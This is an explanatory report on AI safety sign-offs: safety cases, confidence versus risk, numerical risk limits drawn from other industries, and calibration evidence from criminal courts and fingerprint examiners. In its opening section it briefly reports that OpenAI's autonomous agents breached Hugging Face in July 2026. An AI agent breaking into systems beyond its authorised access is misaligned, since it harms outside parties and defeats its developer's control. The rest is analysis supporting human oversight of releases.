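# How much confidence a safety sign-off on an AI model requires, and whether a chain of evidence can justify it

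## What a safety sign-off decides and what confidence means

A safety sign-off is a decision by a named person or body that an AI model may go on to its next stage of training, use or release. This report is about frontier models, which are general-purpose systems about as capable as any that exist, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Whoever signs accepts that a statement about the model, called the safety claim, is true. One such claim is that the model cannot give an untrained person real help towards a biological weapon.

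A model needs more than one sign-off on its way to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists three stages: research, when the company trains and tests a model in sealed computing environments; internal deployment, when employees use it for practical work; and external deployment, when it reaches customers. Each move to the next stage requires a safety review. The earlier reviews matter because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company can use it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI has since restructured the research systems that contain its models.

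Who signs off varies by company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes a recommendation, the company's leadership approves or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. At Anthropic, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the chief executive, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, among others, can each veto big advances in capability. A government may also take part in the decision. Dawn's *OpenAI to unveil GPT-5.6 on Thursday after delaying launch* relayed a report, from one unnamed source, that the US Department of Commerce had approved that launch in July 2026 after further government testing.

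Few of these people ran the tests, so they depend on documents. OpenAI's framework has Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has Risk Reports, with provision for external review. The safety case is the most demanding document of this kind because its writer has to do more than report results.

### The safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use under particular conditions. The main parts of a safety case are claims, evidence, and the argument that connects them.

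Suppose someone claims that a lift can safely carry eight people, and the evidence is a laboratory test in which a sample of cable held five tonnes. They still have to argue that eight people and the cabin weigh far less than five tonnes, that the cable in the shaft is the same make as the sample, and that inspectors will replace it before wear weakens it too much. Any of these steps could be wrong even if the laboratory result is correct.

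The steps that connect the evidence to the claim are also the easiest part to leave out. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point to a published template for a cyber safety case in which the claim that a model "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests on evidence with no argument in between. A reader of such a case learns what the testers found but has to guess why those findings are enough to establish the claim.

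Buhl and colleagues also require the safety case's top claim to be about an outcome, so "we tested the model with the best available techniques" is not enough. They treat the system as unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it is safe. The case holds only within a stated scope. In their worked sketch, that scope includes a margin for a year of expected improvement in prompting and in the software around the model. Once improvements use up the margin, the developer has to write a new case.

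Safety cases are much older than the AI industry. Feakins and colleagues trace their formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Firms in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally assured safety by following design rules for their products. Buhl and colleagues write that after a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules did not encourage firms to assess the safety of their systems as a whole. Safety cases offered an alternative, and they spread to defence, aerospace and self-driving cars.

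AI developers and governments took up the idea of safety cases around 2024. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, started a research programme on them that year. It adopted the Ministry of Defence's definition, which asks for a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case". By then Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both included something like a safety case in their plans for more capable models. AISI acknowledged that nobody could yet build a full safety case for models far more capable than those of 2024, because the methods it would need were open research problems. Two years later OpenAI issued guidelines for safety cases covering reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns by trial and reward. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* quotes the company calling them "an aspirational north star we are building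 towards" and acknowledging how hard it is to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. Feakins and colleagues object more specifically to their use in AI. Advocates cite the record of safety cases in other industries, but there the safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made over years, with tests as one step among many. AI developers, on their reading, mostly write the case at the end, based on testers having found nothing wrong. If developers use the name without following the practice, they cannot claim its track record. That seems right, and it means that a signer should judge a safety case by its contents and give it no credit for the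 format alone.

### Model M, and two different probabilities

Consider an invented model, M. Its developer wants to release it with safeguards: filters that block dangerous requests and monitoring that flags suspicious accounts. The safety claim is that, with its safeguards, M will not enable an attack killing more than 1,000 people in its first year. (All figures for M, here and later, are illustrative.)

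The word "enable" needs a definition before anyone puts a number on this claim. Here the claim is about M and its safeguards, and it means that nobody will be able to get from M, within the year, the help that such an attack would need. The claim can then be false even if nobody dies, because the safeguards may have a gap that no capable attacker finds.

Confidence is the probability that the safety claim is true, given the evidence, and doubt is one minus confidence. Risk is the probability of the harm, whether or not the claim is true. Suppose confidence in M's claim is 99%, so doubt is 1%, and that if the claim is false, there is a 1-in-50 chance that someone will exploit the gap to carry out the attack within the year. The risk is then 1% of 1 in 50, or 1 in 5,000. If the claim instead means only that no such attack will happen, doubt and risk are the same number, so a signer who confuses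 the two readings will be wrong by a factor of fifty in this example.

Confidence in a claim is more confusing when the claim is itself about a probability. In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues call a risk unacceptable if the yearly probability of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is at least 1 in 10 million. If a developer claims that the probability is below that threshold, one can still ask how probable it is that the claim is true.

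*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) explains confidence using the example of a weather forecaster who predicts sun all day tomorrow. On 1 in 20 of the past occasions when she made such a forecast, it was not sunny. If her past record is a guide to the future, she can say she is 95% confident in the forecast. The 95% describes her way of forecasting and the reasons behind it, rather than the forecast itself. The same distinction applies if she forecasts a probability, such as "The chance of rain is below 10%", because how often her statements of that kind turn out to be sound is still a fact about her.

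The analogy separates the two ideas well, but it overstates how much evidence AI developers have. A forecaster gets a new result every day, while nobody has a set of past models like M, each with a verdict on whether its safety claim was true, from which to derive a figure of 95%. Any figure in M's file has to come from judgment and tests.

The word "confidence" is also ambiguous, because it can apply to an argument or to the claim it supports. Barrett and colleagues at one point describe zero confidence as a zero probability that the argument adequately supports the claim. This rates the argument, and a claim can be true even when the argument for it is worthless, just as a lift may be safe even if nobody tested the cable. A signer who reads a worthless argument should therefore be as sure of the claim as she was before reading it.

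### Strong claims and strong confidence

A developer has some freedom in how to word the claim, and Barrett and colleagues describe two strategies. The developer can make a strong claim, such as that the system poses no cyber risk, and accept lower confidence in it. Or the developer can make a weaker claim, such as that the probability of harm above a certain size is no more than some percentage, and have more confidence in it.

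These are different products, even where the totals agree. Take two files on M:

- The first claims that M will not enable the attack, with 99% confidence.
- The second claims that the chance of such an attack in the first year is at most 1 in 100, with 99.99% confidence.

In the worst case, the attack is certain to happen whenever the claim is false. The first file then allows a risk of up to 1%, all of it from doubt about the claim. The second allows up to 0.9999 × 0.01 + 0.0001, which is also about 1%, but the developer has openly conceded nearly all of that risk. With the first file, it makes sense for the signer to ask for more testing, which could shrink the doubt or expose the gap. With the second, which offers higher confidence in a weaker claim, more certainty about the same claim is nearly useless, so the signer has to ask for better safeguards or for evidence that would support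 a stronger claim. A signer who hears only "99%" or only "99.99%" can't tell which of these to ask for.

### Odds, and what a piece of evidence is worth

Odds show differences between high levels of confidence more clearly than percentages, since 99% and 99.9% look much alike. The odds on a claim are confidence divided by doubt, so 90% is 9 to 1, 99% is 99 to 1, and 99.9% is 999 to 1. Going from 99% to 99.9% multiplies the odds by about ten, roughly as much as going from 90% to 99%.

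Evidence moves odds by multiplying them. The multiplier is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability, then takes a very simple form:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose the person who must sign for M starts with odds of 3 to 1 that the claim is true, or 75% confidence. A red team (people whose job is to attack the safeguards) spends two weeks trying to get dangerous help out of M and gets none. If the claim is true, the chance of that result was 96% rather than 100%, because graders sometimes mistake a harmless answer for a dangerous one. If the claim is false, the team would still have found nothing 32% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 96 divided by 32, which is 3. Multiplying the starting odds by 3 gives 9 to 1, or 90%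 confidence.

Counting gives the same answer. If 300 of 400 models like M have a true safety claim and 100 have a false one, the red team finds nothing on 288 of the 300 and on 32 of the 100. Of these 320 clean results, 288, or 90%, belong to models whose claim is true.

The clean result was informative mainly because the team had only a 32% chance of missing a real gap. Had that chance been 96%, the ratio would have been 1 and the signer would have learned nothing from the clean result, however long the report. AISI likewise argues that a search that finds no problems justifies trust only alongside a positive argument that the search was reliable, for instance that the red team was capable and had good reason to try.

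The starting odds also matter, and there is no agreed value for them. AISI notes that researchers disagree strongly about how likely severe risks are and how well particular safety methods work. Two signers can both do the arithmetic correctly on the same red-team exercise and reach different levels of confidence. Someone who began at even odds on M would end at 3 to 1, or 75%, which is where the first signer started.

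Going further gets expensive. From 9 to 1, reaching 99% takes new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11, and reaching 99.9% takes a ratio of 111, which means a result that would turn up less than once in a hundred times if the claim were false. (Sending the same red team back for another fortnight will not simply multiply the odds by 3 again, since it may well miss the same gap twice.)

In some other fields, standards tie the amount of assurance work to the level of risk, as ISO 26262 does for vehicle electronics and DO-178C does for aircraft software. Barrett and colleagues observe that frontier AI has no such standard, so developers have to determine how much assurance work is enough. The signer for M therefore has to decide how high confidence in the claim must be, given the consequences of being wrong, and whether the evidence a developer can gather before release can justify that much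 confidence.

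## Setting the required confidence from the stakes

A signer can work out how much confidence she needs from what a right decision would gain and what a wrong one would cost. Suppose that releasing M brings a benefit B if no attack follows and a loss L if one does. Refusing brings neither, so it counts as zero. If p is the probability of the attack, approving is better than refusing on average only if

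(1 − p) × B > p × L

Collecting the terms in p on one side gives B > p × (B + L), so the signer should approve only if

p < B / (B + L)

If B = 1 and L = 9,999 for M, the attack is about ten thousand times as bad as the release is good, and the limit on the risk is 1 in 10,000. These figures are illustrative, like all the others for M.

To set the required confidence from this, the signer also needs to know how probable the attack is if the safety claim is false. The most cautious assumption is that the attack would be certain. The probability of an attack then equals the probability that the claim is false, so she needs 99.99% confidence in the claim. This assumption is strict, since most gaps in a model's safeguards will not lead to such an attack within the year, and relaxing it later will lower the required confidence.

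Equivalently, the odds on the claim must exceed L divided by B, which here is 9,999 to 1. The signer who had reached odds of 9 to 1 after the red team found nothing in two weeks would need new evidence with a likelihood ratio above 1,111.

If the attack killed exactly 1,000 people and nothing else counted as a loss, a ratio of L to B of 9,999 would put the benefit of releasing M at a tenth of one life, which is hard to believe for a product with millions of users. The ratio makes more sense if "more than 1,000" covers attacks that kill hundreds of thousands, or if B is small because the alternative to releasing M today is releasing it next month. A signer who adopts a ratio like this should know which of these she is assuming.

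### Why evidence alone cannot set the limit

The test results did not determine the signer's choice of 9,999. Philosophers of science call this the problem of inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas recounts in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that philosophers reacted to the cultural conflicts of the 1930s and 1940s by separating how scientists discover an idea from how they justify it. They held that justification should rest on reason and evidence alone. In the 1950s and 1960s, several philosophers pointed out that values also play a part in justification.

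*The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) gives the best-known version of the argument. Scientists must accept or reject hypotheses as part of their work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's examples, we would want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Courts do something similar when they require stronger proof in criminal cases than in civil ones. Rudner also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had framed the question that way at all.

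In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) agreed that values determine how much evidence is enough, and concluded that scientists should stop accepting hypotheses. Suppose a laboratory finds no live virus in a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and must decide whether to accept the hypothesis that the whole batch is safe. A doctor who wants to inoculate children needs more confidence than a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys, so a single verdict can't be right for both. If the laboratory reports a probability instead, the doctor and the vet can each decide whether it is high enough given their own stakes.

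Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 97% has to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 97%, and that accepting this hypothesis also requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he considered the objection one of the strongest against his view, and he acknowledged that his view presupposes a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities.

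Whoever is right about scientists, the person who signs for M is in the position of Jeffrey's doctor. She can't just pass a probability on to somebody else, because she has to either release M or withhold it. Similarly, in Jeffrey's example of skating on a frozen lake, a skater who is 80% sure the ice will hold still has to either skate or stay off. If she declines to decide about M, it stays unreleased, so she has in effect refused.

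Jeffrey's argument is still good advice for the people who report to her. A laboratory that labels M "safe" has used some ratio of loss to benefit without telling her what it is. As in the example of the monkeys and the children, the label might be reasonable for use by fifty of the developer's own staff but far too generous for a public release. She is better off with the laboratory's probability that M is safe and the reasons for it.

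Even so, some value judgments remain in the laboratory. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's original argument was faulty, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly because of how they have to communicate their results. In M's case, a tester who must tick "low", "medium" or "high" has to decide whether a 3% chance of dangerous help counts as low, and her decision depends on what she thinks the signer will do with the answer.

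### Numerical limits elsewhere

Regulators in other industries have set limits on risk for decades. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) is the main survey of these limits for AI purposes. All the figures in the table come from it except the American figure for reactor cores, which is a long-standing benchmark of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

| Setting | Event | Limit |
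|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear plants | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million |
| US nuclear plants | Damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| UK transport of dangerous substances | Accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 per year, acceptable at 1 in 1 million |
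| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | Accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in 1 billion per year, acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

Aviation's limit of one in a billion applies to one hour of one aircraft's flight, while M's limit of 1 in 10,000 covers a whole year of use by everyone. M's limit is therefore better compared with the yearly risk for a whole fleet. A fleet that flies 10 million hours a year at exactly aviation's limit would suffer such a failure about once in a hundred years. M's limit is a hundred times stricter than that, though M's harm would also be greater than the loss of one aircraft.

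Damage to a reactor's core may not hurt anyone, because the reactor has a containment building around it. Similarly, a false safety claim about M need not lead to any deaths. It would therefore be a mistake to compare the 1 in 10,000 figure for core damage with M's limit on the attack itself, even though the numbers match.

The British figures come in pairs because of an approach to tolerable risk associated with the country's Health and Safety Executive. The operator may not go ahead if the risk is above the upper limit, and the regulator requires nothing more if it is below the lower one. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Critics find this middle band vague, but it gives the operator a reason to keep reducing the risk, whereas the formula for M gives the developer none once the risk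 is below 1 in 10,000.

For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from 1 in a million in the British case to 1 in 100 billion in the Swiss one, a factor of 100,000. Part of the gap comes from how much weight each regulator gives to large accidents. The Dutch nuclear regulator, for instance, divides the permitted probability by 100 for each tenfold increase in deaths, giving 1 in a billion a year for 1,000 deaths. M's limit of 1 in 10,000 would be unacceptable even under the British transport rule, and it is a thousand times looser than the 1 in 10 million that Buhl and colleagues used in their sketch of a safety case.

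Most regulators nonetheless seem to have copied a number from another industry. Koessler and colleagues found few that had weighed costs and benefits systematically. Shipping regulators were a notable exception. They took a ratio of benefit to risk from aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, and measured the benefit by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue would be a poor measure for AI, because a scientific advance may be worth far more to society than to the company whose model made it. But they think AI may still need its own weighing of costs and benefits, because there is no industry with comparable benefits to copy from.

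### Proposals for AI

AI has no agreed limit of this kind. Companies mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer promises stronger safeguards. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) object in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that such thresholds mainly capture whether a harm is possible and often neglect how likely it is. Likelihood also depends on circumstances outside the model, such as how many people want to carry out an attack and how well society can defend itself.

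Companies that write about acceptable risk tend to do so loosely. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) lists the lack of a well-defined risk tolerance among the main deficiencies of company policies. One policy promised to reduce risk to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored it 10% for defining its risk tolerance in words. The graders asked the company to state the maximum probability it would accept for a given severity of harm, and added that a company operates with some tolerance whether or not it writes one down.

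Koessler and colleagues make the fullest case for numerical risk limits. A company that fixes its limit in advance can't decide after the tests that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Using the same unit for cyberattacks and biological weapons stops it from being strict about one and lax about the other. But estimates of AI risk are unreliable, and a strict limit gives the company a motive to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore propose using the limits mainly to help decide where to set capability thresholds. The limits would also inform individual decisions, but not determine them. Crossing one might, for example, oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, who might have a veto.

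They would also prefer regulators to choose the number, because the people at risk are mostly outside the company. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, similarly argue that governments, universities and civil society should help set the thresholds for AI, since food and drug makers are not the sole judges of their own products' safety. They also ask for a margin of safety. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires one, to cover later improvements in a model's abilities, tests that missed some of those abilities, and users who get around its safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave the margin out. If M's signer thought its developer might have underestimated the risk tenfold, she would need an estimate of 1 in 100,000 to be confident that the risk was within a limit of 1 in 10,000.

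A 2025 proposal from AI safety research would limit the total chance of existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably final) to 0.25% over an AI company's lifetime. The figure is explicitly a guess at how much risk most people's moral views would let a company take without further delay, assuming no outside pressure to hurry. Ideally the limit would cover the whole industry, since with a separate limit for each company, the total risk would grow with the number of companies. The figure looks lenient next to those in the table, given how much worse the harm is, but according to the proposal, companies are still unlikely to be able to show that they meet it if they build AI that surpasses top human experts within four years.

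### Fifty releases a year

Unlike most limits, a lifetime limit counts all of a company's models together. M's limit covers only one release, but the risks of many releases add up. Suppose AI companies together make 50 releases a year, each carrying exactly the permitted 1 in 10,000 risk of leading to an attack. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one release leads to an attack is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, in one year and nearly 5% over ten years.

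*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives the general rule for converting a hazard rate into a probability. The hazard rate is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard over time gives a total H, and the probability of at least one catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). When H is small, the probability is almost equal to H, which is why 50 times 1 in 10,000 was a good enough estimate above. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of about 11%.

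The paper also distinguishes the danger of having a model in the world, which lasts as long as people use it, from the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Both dangers apply to M. The safety claim covers only one year, so if M stays in use longer, as it may, counting only each model's first year understates the total danger. A signer who approves a further stage of training also takes on some of the training danger before there is any release to count.

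If society wanted to keep the combined risk of all 50 releases to 1 in 10,000 a year, each release could carry a risk of only 1 in 500,000. If a false claim means certain harm, as assumed before, each release would need 99.9998% confidence. A total limit can also be divided among different kinds of harm from one model. The American regulator of rocket launches used to set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast, but replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. A developer who set a limit of 1 in 10,000 for each of M's biological, chemical and cyber risks would allow a total risk of about 3 in 10,000. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a risk budget for AI that sets a limit for each component of a system, such as its datasets, hardware and models.

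If each release is worth its risk, fifty of them together are too, because they also bring fifty times the benefit. The accumulated risk therefore does not, strictly speaking, show that 1 in 10,000 was too lenient. But the fiftieth model of the year may do little that the other forty-nine can't, and its B should then be much smaller than 1. People may also reasonably refuse a 5% chance of mass killing per decade, even though every signer calculated correctly. No signer for a single release is in a position to make that choice for them, which is a good reason for someone to set a limit on the total risk.

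### The cost of delay

B is the benefit the world gives up when the signer refuses, so the formula already accounts for the objection developers can raise, that this much caution keeps useful models from helping anyone. If M would speed up vaccine research enough to make its release ten times as valuable, B becomes 10 and the limit rises to about 1 in 1,000.

In practice, though, refusing usually means testing for longer, which gives up only the benefits of the extra months. If M's benefit of 1 is spread evenly over its first year, three more months of testing and repairs give up 0.25. They are worthwhile if they cut the risk by more than 0.25 in 9,999, or about 1 in 40,000, which is a quarter of the risk for a model that just meets the limit. So the signer may have good reason to wait even when M has passed, but has little reason to if the extra months would only produce more of the same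 clean results.

A harder version of the objection concerns competitors. If a careful developer stops, a careless one may take the lead, and the careful one can no longer use the best models for safety research. Some people who worry a great deal about catastrophic risk accept this argument and would not want the more responsible companies to pause on their own. Such effects seem to belong in B. However, every company, including the careless ones, can make this argument about itself, and only its own leaders have to believe it. A signer should therefore want someone outside the company to estimate this part of B.

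### Should only the added risk count?

Another objection is that M should be judged only on the danger it adds, which experts call marginal risk. If attackers can get the same help from a search engine or a rival's model, withholding M protects nobody. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this idea to models that anyone can download. It notes that a model adds very little risk if it merely repeats what is already cheap and easy to obtain, but that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically. European transport regulation similarly requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art.

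Koessler and colleagues agree that where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, a limit should usually apply to the increase in risk. They say the increase must be measured in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from sharks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical frequencies, case studies and expert review to estimate the risk when attackers have no language models, then estimates how much the models add. The method needs adjusting for loss of human control over AI, where there is no earlier risk to subtract.

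The dispute is mostly about what to compare the new model with. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers variously use human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model, or a competitor's. If the comparison is always with the latest models, the baseline rises with every release. Twenty models in a row could each add 1 in 10,000 to the yearly risk, raising the total by 1 in 500 even though no signer approved more than her limit. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman and colleagues, 2025) uses marginal risk for comparisons with standard tools such as internet search, but calls it a potential slippery slope. It rejects comparison with every model on the market, since some widely available ones lack adequate safeguards. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies also take account of models they expect from competitors,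 each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

Developers who make the marginal-risk argument also have to apply it to the benefits. Suppose a rival's model already gives attackers 90% of the help that M would, and ordinary users 90% of the benefit. Counting only what M adds cuts both the risk and B to a tenth, so the limit also falls, to about 1 in 100,000, and M is no closer to passing. The argument brings M closer to passing only if M adds proportionally more for honest users than for attackers, which is possible but needs separate evidence.

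Added risk can't replace a limit on total risk, but on balance it is the right measure for deciding whether one release makes the world worse, provided the baseline stays fixed, for instance at the tools available before any comparable AI model existed.

### When nobody can estimate the loss

The most serious objection is that L is unknown. There are few past incidents to learn from. Companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might want to misuse them. Even with perfect forecasts, people would disagree about how to value a life or how much weight to give future generations. Ziosi and colleagues note that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when safety is critical and uncertainty is high, and when harms can't be quantified.

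One response is to avoid probabilities and choose the option whose worst case is least bad, a rule known as minimax. The red team from earlier had a 32% chance of missing a real gap. If the signer releases M whenever the team finds nothing, her expected loss when the claim is false is 32% of 9,999, or about 3,200. If she never releases M, the most she can lose is the benefit of 1. Under minimax, she should therefore refuse, even if she is almost certain that M is safe. Jeffrey described the rule as the counsel of extreme pessimism. He allowed that some situations call for it, but knew of no account of which ones.

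A better response is that the signer doesn't need an exact value for L because, as Jeffrey pointed out, such calculations depend only on ratios. Approving the release commits her to a ratio even if she declines to discuss it. If she approves with 99% confidence in the claim and treats a false claim as certain harm, she is acting as if the attack were at most 99 times as bad as the release is good. Stating the ratio may be enough to show her, or her critics, that 99% is too low.

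She can also try several ratios of loss to benefit and see whether her decision changes. If the loss is 999 times the benefit, she needs 99.9% confidence, and if it is 99,999 times the benefit, she needs 99.999%. Anything that limits the damage from an attack lowers the requirement. If she can't choose between these two ratios, she can still approve the model when the evidence supports 99.9995% confidence, and she should refuse when it supports only 99%. Her ignorance about L matters only when her confidence falls between the two requirements. To tell whether it does, she needs to know how far to trust a stated confidence of 99% or more.

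## How often confident people turn out to be wrong

A signer who says she is 99.99% confident in M's safety claim is also making a claim about how often she is wrong, as was the weather forecaster who was 95% confident of sun. *Infinite Certainty*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky on the website Read the Sequences, explains that someone who is 99.99% confident of a statement implies she could make 10,000 independent statements with equal confidence and be wrong, on average, about once. If her errors do come at that rate, she is well calibrated.

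For M's signer, the comparable statements would be verdicts on 10,000 other models, each with its own safeguards and with evidence that looked equally strong to her. At 50 releases a year, they would take her 200 years. Nobody can check her claim directly, but people in other lines of work have given confident verdicts that researchers could later check.

People can be overconfident even about claims that feel certain. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could be right 99.99% of the time about claims like "53 is a prime number", because he thinks they would make more than one mistake in 10,000 such claims if each needed a fresh method. He mentions an anecdote that Peter de Blanc (2008) later told on his own blog, about a friend who was completely sure that 7 is prime and went on to accept the same bet on one number after another. The friend lost $100 on 51, which is 3 × 17. He may have simply grown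 careless, and someone who has divided 53 by 2, 3, 5 and 7 is entitled to be surer than he was. But he accepted the bet on 51 on the same terms as the bet on 7, so his willingness to bet didn't show how well he had checked.

### Criminal courts

Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. Wrongful convictions are hard to count, because courts would already be using any reliable way to identify innocent defendants. Justice Antonin Scalia of the US Supreme Court nevertheless put the error rate of American criminal convictions at 0.027%.

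Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014), in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*, call this figure silly. It comes from dividing the known exonerations, nearly all in a small subset of murder and rape cases, by all felony convictions, including those for car theft and tax evasion. About 95% of felony convictions follow a plea bargain, and hardly anyone re-examines those cases. The calculation therefore counts every error that nobody looked for as a correct verdict.

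Gross and colleagues looked instead at death sentences, which lawyers and courts do keep re-examining. Between 1973 and 2004, American courts sentenced 7,482 people to death. The authorities had exonerated 117 of them, or 1.6%, in proceedings that began by the end of 2004. But many of the others had been on death row for only a year or two, and an exoneration takes about ten years on average. Courts had reduced the sentences of many more to life in prison, after which the search for mistakes largely stops. Prisoners who no longer faced execution won exoneration at about an eighth of the rate of those who did.

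To correct for this, Gross and colleagues used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when patients drop out of a trial early. Suppose courts sentence 1,000 people to death. Over the first ten years, courts exonerate 20 of them, and then 480 move to life sentences. Over the next ten years, courts exonerate 10 of the 500 who remain on death row. In total, 30 of the 1,000 are exonerated, or 3%. But in each decade, courts exonerated 2% of the people who were still on death row and whose cases still had full attention. Someone who stayed there for all 20 years would have had a 1 − 0.98 × 0.98, or about 4%, chance of exoneration.

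Applied to the real data, the method gives 4.1% after 21.4 years, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.8% to 5.2%. It assumes that the people who left death row were as likely to win exoneration, had they stayed, as those who did stay. Gross and colleagues doubt this themselves, since judges are more willing to reduce a sentence when they suspect that the prisoner is innocent. They tried other assumptions:

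- If nobody who left death row by execution or resentencing would ever have won exoneration, the estimate falls to 2.2%.
- If the executed had no chance and the resentenced had twice the average chance, it rises to 4.4%.
- If one in five exonerated prisoners was in fact guilty, it falls from 4.1% to 3.3%.

Gross and colleagues consider their 4.1% estimate conservative, partly because their method counts as guilty all 216 prisoners who spent more than 21.4 years on death row without exoneration. A reviewer suggested a different model, in which only some prisoners ever get a campaign on their behalf. They thought this would be a valuable check but lacked the data to do it properly.

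With any of these changes, the estimate is still far above Scalia's figure, which is about 150 times lower. The estimate does not apply to other crimes. Gross and colleagues suggest that murder verdicts may be wrong more often than most verdicts, because the authorities are more willing to pursue a killing on weak evidence.

An AI developer can easily repeat Scalia's mistake by arguing that its models are safe because none of the forty earlier ones led to a disaster. Most of those forty were probably too weak to cause one, and for the rest, the developer is counting every gap that nobody looked for as a success.

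### Fingerprint examiners

Researchers who collect fingerprints themselves know which ones match, so they can measure errors without waiting for an exoneration. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) gave 169 practising examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. They made the test hard by taking the non-matching pairs from difficult searches of an FBI database with prints from 580 million fingers.

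In 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, the examiners declared a match six times, a false positive rate of about 0.15%. When the prints came from the same finger, they wrongly ruled out a match 7.5% of the time, a rate about fifty times higher. Ulery and colleagues partly attribute this difference to a professional culture that treats a false match as the more serious error.

If the people who approve AI models are more afraid of delaying a good product than of passing a dangerous one, their rate of false passes (unsafe models evaluated as safe) may be closer to the 7.5% than the 0.1%.

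The 0.1% error rate in the latent fingerprint black box study is the share of non-matching pairs that examiners called a match. The share of declared matches that are wrong also depends on how many of the pairs really match. In the test, 59% of the relevant pairs did, and about 2 in 1,000 declared matches were wrong. The National Institute of Justice, in *The History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study*, misread the 0.1% rate as meaning that one in every 1,000 declared matches was wrong.

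Suppose instead that only 1 pair in 100 matches, and that examiners perform as they did in the test. Out of 100,000 pairs, they would correctly match about 620 and falsely match about 145, so 19% of their declared matches would be wrong. Similarly, if most of the models a reviewer sees are unsafe, many of the models she passes can be unsafe even if she rarely passes an unsafe one.

Examiners declared a match for about 62% of matching pairs and 0.15% of non-matching pairs, a likelihood ratio of about 420. If M's signer started at odds of 3 to 1 and had a reviewer who could tell safe models from unsafe ones equally well, the reviewer's approval would raise her odds to about 1,260 to 1, or 99.92%. Even with such an extraordinary reviewer, she would be well short of the 9,999 to 1 she needs if a false claim means certain harm.

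These results come from single examiners who knew they were being tested. Laboratories often have a second examiner check a declared match. No two examiners in the study made the same false match, so a second examiner who did not know the first verdict would probably have caught all six. A second check would have helped less with missed matches, because many examiners made the same mistake on some pairs. Ulery and colleagues estimated that two examiners would both wrongly rule out the same match 0.85% of the time, about three times as often as if their errors were independent.

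Later studies had broadly similar results. In *Accuracy and reproducibility of latent print decisions on comparisons from searches*, Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025) tested 156 examiners and found a false-match rate of 0.2% and a missed-match rate of 4.2%. Examiners also sometimes change their own decisions. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 examiners after about seven months, and the examiners repeated 89% of their declared matches. Most of the changed decisions became "inconclusive".

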